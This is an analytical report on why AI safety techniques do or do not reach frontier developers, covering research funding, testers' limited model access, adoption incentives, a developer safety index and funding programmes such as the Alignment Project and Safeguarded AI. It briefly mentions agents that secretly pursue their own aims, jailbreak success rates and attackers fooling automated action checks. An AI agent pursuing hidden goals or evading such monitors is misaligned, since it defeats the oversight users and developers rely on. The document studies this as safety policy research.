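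Money for computing research in general has become more concentrated rather than scarcer. According to Allen and Taufer, median research spending at US computing departments that grant doctorates rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025, but in the last year almost all the growth went to the best-funded departments. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A small group with a promising safety technique therefore probably has a worse chance of a grant than it did a few years ago.

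Allen and Taufer also argue that professors are short of time because they have to write proposals, manage budgets and teach. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) supports this. It studied researchers who do experiments or interviews with people, and its respondents ranked lack of time as their biggest resource problem, followed by funding. One of them estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. That can't be true of work on large models, but it suggests that money rarely prevents a first experiment.

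Engineering is another likely gap. Only 1.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied were mainly about software tools or infrastructure. A developer can't easily use a technique that exists only as a researcher's experimental code, and a professor gets little credit for turning that code into more reliable software.

### Access that money can't buy

Outsiders can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as certain activations or word probabilities. White-box access includes the full activations and the weights. Training a probe on a frontier model requires its activations, which developers generally don't sell.

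*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "highly limited" and says that developers decide whether outside testers get even black-box access. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access to some models before release, as have the non-profits METR and Apollo Research in pilot projects, but most academics have no comparable access.

Testers' conditions seem to have been getting worse. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had only days to study a model before release, where they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such limits can prevent statistically significant results. If a model does something dangerous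 once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At ten queries a minute, it takes 50 hours to check for just one kind of behaviour under one set of conditions.

Some of the testers' problems are about money. One company that wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws found that each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000. But Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seemed to result from AI companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said.

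These testers look for dangers in finished models, but a researcher trying to get a new technique adopted needs the same permission. As in the valley of death model, something is missing between research and use, but here it belongs to the company that would adopt the technique. nanoGriptech would have been in the same position if it could have tested its adhesive only in a carmaker's factory, by invitation. A developer that badly wanted a technique tested could run the test itself or let the inventor in, so a lack of access is partly a sign of a weak motive. But a developer may also reasonably worry about leaks of its weights, its trade secrets or its users' data.

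Lack of access also makes it hard to learn from what developers have already done. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) reports that developers almost never release the reward models and evaluation software behind some kinds of safety claim. An academic who reads that a method worked at frontier scale usually cannot check the result.

### What companies and universities publish

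Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six leading US universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness", then had a language model discard the papers that weren't about safety or reliability. A language model also sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight subjects.

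Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution a share. If two of a paper's ten authors work at OpenAI, the paper adds 0.2 to OpenAI's total. The figures below use this method.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Of these, on safety or reliability | 438 (12%) | 255 (17%) |
| Of all papers, on high-risk uses and harms after release | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |
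| Average citations per paper on generative AI | 22 | 78 |

The companies gave safety a slightly larger share of their published work than the universities did, but their safety papers increasingly concerned alignment and pre-release testing. Few dealt with what happens once people use a model, for instance in medicine or finance, or when it persuades or misinforms them. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk that directs attention to the model itself.

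This is evidence about motive, but papers are a poor measure of what companies do. Only four papers in the collection discussed moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. A company may also study a harm but not publish the results, for instance because they could help someone sue it. The data also omit papers that appear only on Meta's website and the 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, and they end in March 2025. The language models assessed papers using only their titles and abstracts.

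The companies' motives can't be the whole explanation. Universities have no commercial reason to avoid studying the harms of released products, yet only 6% of their papers covered these subjects, compared with 4% of the companies' papers. Strauss and colleagues point to another obstacle, the lack of data on how people use the models. *Whose Safety* (2026) found the same pattern in a different collection of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 93.8% relied on automated measurements and only 0.8% drew on deployed systems.

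Academics' incentives probably contribute. A benchmark score is quick to produce and easy to publish, even if a developer learns little from it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks in universities and companies. They found that the benchmarks were less useful for evaluating deployed systems than they were meant to be. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but Branscomb and Auerswald had the same worry about scientists who stop once they have a publishable result.

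Strauss and colleagues also noticed surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, although academics constantly move between the two. This supports Branscomb's view that knowledge travels better through people than through papers. It also means that a researcher who stays at a university may have few contacts inside a developer.

### What developers select for

The computing power a safety technique uses matters even to a developer with plenty of money, because it has a limited number of chips, and a chip checking conversations for misuse can't serve paying customers at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Its main example assumes shares of 45%, 50% and 5%.

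Users notice delays and wrongly refused requests. A filter that wrongly refuses one request in a thousand will make 100,000 such mistakes a day on a service that handles 100 million daily requests. Google gave false alarms extra weight for this reason when it chose its misuse probe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic's early classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but needed substantial computing power and refused some harmless requests. Anthropic's later work with probes greatly reduced the computing power the classifiers needed, which suggests that strong protection alone was not enough.

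Developers also reject techniques that make a product less capable. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports on interviews with AI developers in Europe about 19 ways of protecting privacy. Most had heard of the techniques but often saw the more advanced ones as too expensive, too slow or too damaging to the system's usefulness. The interviewees weren't frontier developers, who have more specialists and might find ways round these problems.

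Reputation and legal exposure can make a safety technique more valuable to a developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned potential shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan also lists the reputation of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business. A serious accident could therefore lose the company sales and investors as well as harm other people. But legal exposure can also discourage safety practices. Strauss and colleagues note that detailed records of how people use a model may reveal bias or leaks of private data, which gives a company a reason not to share them, and perhaps not to collect them.

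Anthropic has goals besides profit. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, explains that as a public benefit corporation it has to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This duty allows its managers to spend money on safety but doesn't set an amount.

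AI agents, which can run commands, edit files and use websites, allow a more systematic comparison between research and use. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. They sorted part of this work into five ways of keeping an agent from doing something its user doesn't want.

| Method | Papers | Products using it, out of 21 |
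|---|---|---|
| Limits on what files and services the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Asking the user to approve actions | 5 | 15 |
| Rules that the user writes | 13 | 14 |
| Labels showing which data the agent can trust | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks that each action fits the user's request | 5 | 0 |

In Wang and colleagues' figures, user-written rules have the most papers, and 14 products use them. This doesn't quite fit their claim that academics have most heavily studied the two methods that nobody uses. Still, the 13 papers on those two methods have led to no known adoption.

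A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the lack of adoption, since a company that can build an agent can afford to try a labelling scheme. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels require users to think about data in an unfamiliar way. Automatic checks require nothing from users, but an attacker may be able to fool the model that does the checking, and users get no explanation when it blocks something harmless. These are the kind of selection criteria that the Darwinian Sea model predicts. The count of zero is less certain for automatic checks, because an outside reviewer might miss checks that users can't see.

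The methods developers adopt aren't necessarily good. Wang and colleagues describe users who face dozens of approval requests for one task and become "OK-button machines". Asking users for approval may have spread partly because it is easy to build and makes them responsible for mistakes.

### Nine developers with the same library

All developers can read the same published research, so a shortage of published techniques can't explain why some are more careful than others. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered.

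Seven outside experts then gave the grades. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the seventh is Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each graded the areas they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the results across areas. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

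| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

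Wealth doesn't explain these differences very well. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world but scores half as high as Anthropic. Z.ai is tiny compared with Alibaba, but their scores are almost identical. Money may matter more for Mistral and DeepSeek, which can't spend as much on testing as the leaders.

The index is a rough guide to adoption. Some indicators concern techniques in use, such as watermarks and protection against harmful fine-tuning, but many concern policies, whistleblowing and openness. The institute can't check most of what companies report, and a company that does good work in secret will score badly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so the scores partly reflect the institute's own aims.

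The experts also noticed that developers increasingly make their promises depend on what other developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now take competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic has said of measures it recommends for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This adds a criterion that a researcher can't influence by improving the technique. Suppose a safeguard drives away 2% of a developer's customers because rivals don't have it. If every developer adopts it, those customers can't avoid it by switching, so the developer loses almost none of them.

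### Applying the investment model

The sequential investment model by Ford and colleagues helps to separate a lack of resources from a lack of motive. Suppose a technique has worked on small models. A test at frontier scale costs $3 million and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, adopting the technique costs the developer $10 million over the life of a model, including engineers, computing and lost customers. The public would gain $100 million from adoption. (The numbers are invented, and interest is zero.)

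After a successful test, the developer will adopt the technique if it is worth more than $10 million to the company. If the developer also has to pay for testing, the technique must be worth more than $16 million, because it takes two $3 million tests on average to get one success.

| Value to the developer | Without outside help | If someone else pays for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Over $16 million | Developer tests the technique and adopts it if it works | Same result, but the developer saves money |
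| $10 million to $16 million | Nobody runs the test | Developer adopts it if it works |
| Under $10 million | Nobody runs the test | Developer turns it down even if it works |

Only the middle row is a valley of death that money can bridge. In the bottom row, a public funder might well pay for the original research, because the public stands to gain so much, and might then pay for the test, but the developer still wouldn't adopt the technique. The developer's wealth makes no difference, because a rich company has no more reason than a poor one to spend $10 million on something worth $6 million to it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and reads the filing as downplaying the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

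If many techniques are in the bottom row, we should find working methods that developers don't use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from developers, governments, universities and other organisations, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. For sexual images of children and other image-based abuse, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. These are the contributors' judgements and aren't based on a count of incidents. But many contributors are safety researchers, who have an interest in calling for more research, so their view that existing methods are underused is more credible.

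The model also implies that developers will adopt an existing technique, even without a new research grant, when its value to them rises or its cost falls. OpenAI released its text watermark only after European law required marks on AI-generated text, and probes spread once developers needed cheap monitoring. Both cases fit the model, but two cases chosen because they are well documented are a weak test.

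The model is worse at explaining why developers adopt techniques that bring in no obvious revenue. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting and paid for years of research on interpreting AI models' activations. If "value to the developer" can mean whatever would explain these decisions, such as managers' concern for safety or the company's reputation, the model can't be wrong. It is more useful when someone estimates the costs first. Inoculation prompting, for example, cost so little that even a small value would have been enough to justify it.

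Nobody knows how many techniques belong in each row. Finding out would require a list of techniques that had worked at frontier scale, with developers' reasons for accepting or refusing them, and developers don't publish their refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is little evidence on what stops companies from meeting their voluntary commitments or on how to get developers to adopt safeguards. Outsiders can also rarely run the test at frontier scale, so a technique in the middle row looks the same to them as one in the bottom row, a promising paper with no public follow-up.

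### More ideas than anyone can test

AI is making it easier to produce ideas. If researchers can come up with hypotheses faster than they can check them, the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing.

This probably applies only partly to safety research. A biologist with a new hypothesis may have to grow cells for weeks, but many safety experiments are entirely software, which AI can help write and run. The backlog of small experiments on open models might therefore shrink. But academics need a developer's permission to use its models' activations or its user traffic, and AI can't give them that, so the backlog is more likely to grow for tests on frontier models.

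Suppose a developer's staff can properly evaluate 20 outside techniques a year, and the number of plausible ones rises from 200 to 600. The developer now evaluates one in 30 instead of one in ten. It may still find 20 good ones, but it has to choose them from titles, abstracts and recommendations, which favours researchers its staff already know. More grants for new techniques would make this worse unless somebody also paid for sorting and checking them. The shortage is then of reliable information about which techniques work, as Branscomb and Auerswald found among investors in 2001. Developers could use AI for some of the sorting, but a model that can't distinguish sound experiments from ones that merely make a technique look good would add techniques to the list without identifying which ones work.

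### Is it a sea if a few companies own it?

Branscomb and Auerswald imagined inventors among many angel investors, venture funds and corporate partners, so an inventor rejected by one could try another. But a safety researcher who wants to reach the most capable models has to convince one of a handful of companies. According to Allen and Taufer, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none that came from a university. Critics of the Darwinian Sea can fairly say that a few large buyers do the selecting here, and that "survival of the fittest" means only that a technique suits what three or four companies want.

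A good but unusual idea is more likely to be taken up when there are more buyers. Suppose each buyer has a 20% chance of recognising such an idea. If they judge it independently, the chance that at least one takes it up is 89% with ten buyers and 49% with three. If the three think alike, because they hire from the same places and watch each other closely, the chance could be little better than 20%.

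But there can be a lot of competition between techniques even when there are few buyers. At Google, probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and one probe design then outperformed another. Ideas also compete across companies. Google tried and rejected a probe design by researchers who later worked on Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic chose Google's watermark over the University of Maryland's. These cases all involve variation, selection and retention, as does animal breeding, which Darwin discussed at the start of *On the Origin of Species*.

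This reply works when several techniques do the same job and the developer wants that job done, but it works less well when no developer wants the job done. Google will choose the better of two misuse monitors, but competition inside Google won't produce a way for outsiders to check its safety claims unless Google wants one. The existence of smaller developers doesn't help much, since those in the index scored lower than the leaders and seem unlikely to adopt a safety technique that the leaders have refused.

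Companies that build products on other developers' models can also adopt some safety techniques. Several of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues reviewed come from such companies. These companies can limit an agent's access without asking the model's developer, but they can't change how the developer trains the model or read activations that the developer keeps private. Techniques applied outside a model therefore have more potential adopters in the Darwinian Sea than techniques that work inside it.

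## What would each picture have a funder of safety research do?

If the valley of death is the right picture, a funder should pay for the middle stages, after a technique has worked in a paper but before anyone has tried it on a frontier model. If the Darwinian Sea is right, more of the money should go towards helping developers find and judge techniques and giving them reasons to use the good ones. The advice overlaps, because paying for a well-run trial also produces information that developers can use to judge the technique. But the two models can still lead a funder with a fixed budget to opposite choices.

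### Paying for the middle

A funder who accepts the valley picture would look for techniques with good results on small models and pay to test them on larger ones. The grants would pay for computing power and for engineers, since a professor's experimental code is rarely fit to run on a developer's systems. The funding would end once a developer had enough evidence to take over the work.

Some American states have tried this with ordinary technology. Branscomb and Auerswald describe a $20 million fund in Kentucky that offered university researchers up to $75,000 a year for three years if they had a promising technology that was too early to interest a business.

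Similar grants for AI safety are often small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers people doing safety research on open-weight models up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models.

Tests on open models have become more informative as those models have improved. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap is similar for other abilities, researchers can do much of a frontier-scale test without a developer's permission, as long as they don't need the developer's user traffic.

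### Paying for better choices

Under the sea model, a funder would pay for things that help good techniques get noticed. One example is a shared test site, where many teams try their methods under the same conditions and a developer can compare the results. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, describes plans for such a site in *Scaling Trust*. The site, called the Arena, is due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The budget is about £10 million over three years, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

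Exchanges of staff are another option. Kenneth Nussbacher of Affymetrix, a biotechnology company, told Branscomb and Auerswald's Palo Alto workshop that it was valuable to let academics bring their research grants when they joined a company, so that they could keep their academic contacts while moving gradually towards commercial work. A funder of safety research could do the same for a professor who spends a year at a frontier developer. The developer could easily afford the salary, so the grant would mainly help keep the professor free to publish and to leave.

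A cheaper way to bring people together is to give them a shared place to work. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to projects whose members want to work there in person.

Under the model, it is also better to have several funders with different tastes, because any one of them will reject some good ideas. A funder that shares the developers' tastes adds little variety, however much money it gives.

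### Push and pull

Branscomb and Auerswald divide policies into push and pull. Push policies start from the research side, as when an agency funds work closer to reduction to practice. Pull policies start from the business side and make risk-taking more rewarding, for instance by lowering taxes on capital gains. The 1998 House committee, which advised against direct federal bridging, mostly preferred pull policies.

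Branscomb and Auerswald expected both kinds to continue. They thought that programmes combining the two would be "viewed as experimental" for some time, and would have to become "more securely anchored on the research shore" to stay effective and keep political support. This is as much a forecast as a recommendation. They had earlier left open whether agencies that fund academic science should extend their support further towards products. But they were fairly clear that policy should not ignore established companies. They thought these companies had far more money, skill and market experience than anyone else, so policies might work best if one of their aims was to encourage them to develop inventions outside their main business.

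For safety techniques, push could be a grant for a frontier-scale trial, and pull could be a law or government contract that requires certain safeguards. A funder might need both. In the invented example from the investment model, adoption costs the developer $10 million. If the technique is worth only $6 million to the developer, a grant for the trial would not be enough to get it adopted.

Now suppose a new law gives developers without such a safeguard a 10% chance of a $50 million fine. The technique becomes worth $11 million to the company, which is enough to adopt it after a successful trial but less than the $16 million needed to justify paying for the trial too. The law and the grant together can get the technique adopted, although neither could do so alone. (A badly written law could also tie developers to a weak method.)

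### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several governments and charities also support it.

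The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. The average grant was about £450,000. Funding the other 41 at the same rate would have cost about £18 million more. That is a rough upper limit on how much good work the institute turned away for lack of money at that stage, since reviewers may have rejected some of the 41 for other reasons.

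The institute has announced the grants, but most of the example projects are at an early stage and the research can't be judged yet. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict, and will test it "at meaningful scale". LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

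The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that relieves several shortages at once. It offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing "beyond typical academic reach", and advice from the institute's researchers. It also offers investment from private funders for commercial alignment products, which is the part closest to paying for adoption. The rest of the support goes to research. Developers that contribute to the fund may follow the results more closely, but the published terms don't commit them to testing or using anything.

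OpenAI's stated reason for contributing fits the sea model because it is an argument for variety. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

In February the institute promised a second round of the fund for the summer, but it has since closed applications and said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A funding gap like this could leave a project without the second grant it needs, much as a slump in venture capital leaves start-ups without investment.

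The institute's smaller Challenge Fund is aimed closer to adoption. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for proposals that have "clear pathways to impact" and would not go ahead without the money. The second condition is meant to keep the fund from paying for work that others would have funded.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, has changed its plans twice in response to outside events. It began in 2024, aiming to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees of safety. Its founders hoped this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proposed actions against those guarantees.

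The plan included £18 million for a single non-profit to do machine-learning research. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals, then cancelled the award in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the capabilities the money was meant to produce. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase for applications such as energy networks.

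Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the programme's new aims in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She reported that the £18 million went to software tools instead. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This was a problem of adoption that more research would not have solved.

ARIA responded by changing its product and looking for different users, as nanoGriptech did with its nose pads. The programme now concentrates on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software does only what its specification allows. Such proofs used to be very laborious. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI can now do much of the search for proofs, and a small, trusted program can check the result. The likely users include operators of power grids and water systems, who have their own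 reasons to want secure software.

ARIA's current call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million and follows much of the sea model's advice. Three to six teams will each get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build secure software in eight-week cycles. They build for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing it and choosing a new target. ARIA runs a website where applicants can find partners, and introduces teams to possible users. It calls adoption by those users the programme's "ultimate test of success", and may give extra money to a team that is ready to deploy.

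So this programme pays for some adoption work as well as research. But most of it is outside the usual path of a safety technique, because the adopters are mainly people who run software, not the companies that train frontier models. Dalrymple hoped those companies would use the free tools to train models on harder proofs. They would have a commercial motive to do so, but better training exercises mostly make models more capable, and any gain in safety would depend on how people used the proofs.

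Results are still limited. A supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of their work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has not announced the winners from the first batch of cybersecurity applications and is accepting more applications on a rolling basis. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists the upkeep of the tools after that as an open question.

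### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, the smallest of the three programmes at a little over $10 million, has the closest ties to developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share just over $5 million. Judging by their titles, at least seven of the projects measure risks, such as how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Three seem to build safeguards. One of these, by the non-profit Apollo Research, is a black-box monitor for AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. Because it is black-box, it should not need a model's activations, and outsiders could build much of it.

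The fund mainly addresses a shortage of information about dangers. This can encourage adoption indirectly, since a developer that learns its model is good at cyberattacks has more reason to want a misuse monitor. But the fund's published aims are to support independent research and evaluations, and don't include paying developers to install anything. Four companies that would be natural adopters are paying for the research, but the grants are too small to show much about how badly they want the results.

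The fund has also been slow. It called for proposals in late 2024 and announced the recipients in December 2025, though some may have received money earlier. Developers replace their models every few months, so a year is a long delay. During that time, the organisation running the fund announced its own closure, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has paid out two rounds of grants and will spend what is left on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

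| Programme | Budget | Status in 2026 | Main shortages addressed | Pays for adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m | First 60 grants made; closed to applications | Money, computing, expert advice | Only through possible private investment |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Redirected to tools and cybersecurity; accepting proposals | Tools, independent testing, contact with users | Partly, but mostly outside frontier developers |
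| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Two rounds paid; remainder for narrow projects | Information about risks | No |

None of the three has a published scheme for getting an outside technique tested on a frontier developer's models and then used. Individual grantees may arrange this themselves.

### Five million dollars

Suppose a funder can spend $5 million on either ten new papers or one frontier-scale trial of an existing technique. Each paper would get $500,000, roughly the average grant from the Alignment Project or the AI Safety Fund. A developer has agreed to host the trial but has not promised to adopt the technique.

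The funder's choice depends largely on how likely a developer is to test a promising technique at its own expense, and how likely it is to adopt one after somebody else has paid for a successful trial. On the valley model, the first is unlikely and the second is likely, because money was the main obstacle. On the sea model, developers already test more of the techniques they want, and a technique they declined to test probably doesn't suit them.

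| | Valley of death | Darwinian Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance a developer tests a promising technique unaided | 5% | 20% |
| Chance it adopts one after a successful outside-funded trial | 80% | 20% |
| Expected adoptions from ten papers | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Expected extra adoptions from one trial | 0.38 | 0.08 |

These numbers are invented. Both columns assume that three of the ten papers produce a promising technique, that half of promising techniques work at frontier scale, and that developers adopt 80% of the working techniques they chose to test themselves. In the sea column, developers test 20% of promising techniques, so the papers lead to 3 × 20% × 50% × 80% = 0.24 adoptions. The trial adds an adoption only if the developer would not have run it anyway (80%), the technique works (50%) and the developer then adopts it (20%), which gives 0.08 adoptions.

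So the trial is about six times as good as the papers if the valley model is right, and a third as good if the sea model is right. But the funder doesn't need to know which model is right in general, because it can find out more about this particular developer. Even if developers test 20% of promising techniques unaided, the trial is better when the chance of adoption is above 60%. If they test only 5%, the chance of adoption needs to be above 13%.

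The funder could ask the developer to write down in advance how much extra computing and how many wrongly refused requests it would accept, and to promise to adopt the technique if it stays within those limits. It could also ask the developer to share the cost, as the Advanced Technology Program did with companies. A developer that won't contribute $500,000 of its engineers' time is unlikely to spend $10 million on adoption.

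Cheap tests on open models can improve the odds too. The funder could spend $500,000 testing five existing techniques this way and put the remaining $4.5 million into a slightly smaller trial of one that passes. If the tests pass every technique that would work at frontier scale and reject 80% of the rest, the trial's chance of success rises from 50% to 83%. In the sea column, this raises expected adoptions from 0.08 to 0.13, which is still below the figure for the papers, because the developer's lack of interest is a bigger problem than weak technical evidence.

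Some benefits don't appear in the table. Papers can help other researchers even if no developer adopts the method. A failed trial can save others from repeating it, but only if the funder has secured the right to publish the result. One technique may also be worth far more to the public than another, so counting adoptions only partly measures the benefit.

A funder that can get a written commitment to adopt a technique should probably fund the trial, especially if the technique needs a developer's activations or user traffic. Without that commitment, I expect cheap tests on open models and a few new papers would be a better use of the money.

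### How each kind of advice can go wrong

Bridging money may prolong work on techniques that deserve to fail. A $5 million trial of randomized smoothing on a chatbot would not have removed the method's technical limits, but the inventor would still have wanted the trial, and a developer might have too if it were free. Grants can also support groups that are better at winning grants than at producing anything useful, as critics say of some small-business grants.

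Stopping is hard for funders as well. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would deserve ARIA's £18 million award, but he admitted that it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the award so close to the deadline. He changed his mind after a colleague suggested stopping immediately. A funder with less flexible managers might have given the award to the best team even if none deserved it.

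A funder who trusts selection can give developers' preferences too much weight. Better matching between researchers and developers helps developers find methods they already want, so it does little for methods that protect people who aren't their customers. It may also reduce the variety of research if researchers learn to propose only what a few companies like. Evaluators who depend on developers for access may also become reluctant to recommend anything expensive.

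Defenders of selection usually argue that developers know their systems and users better than any funder does. That is a good reason to trust developers on whether a monitor is fast enough or refuses too many harmless requests, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether the public needs it, because the company doesn't bear all the harm of going without it. A funder could therefore accept a developer's technical objections but still support a technique that the developer rejects as unprofitable, if a law, a large customer or a different adopter might make it worth using.
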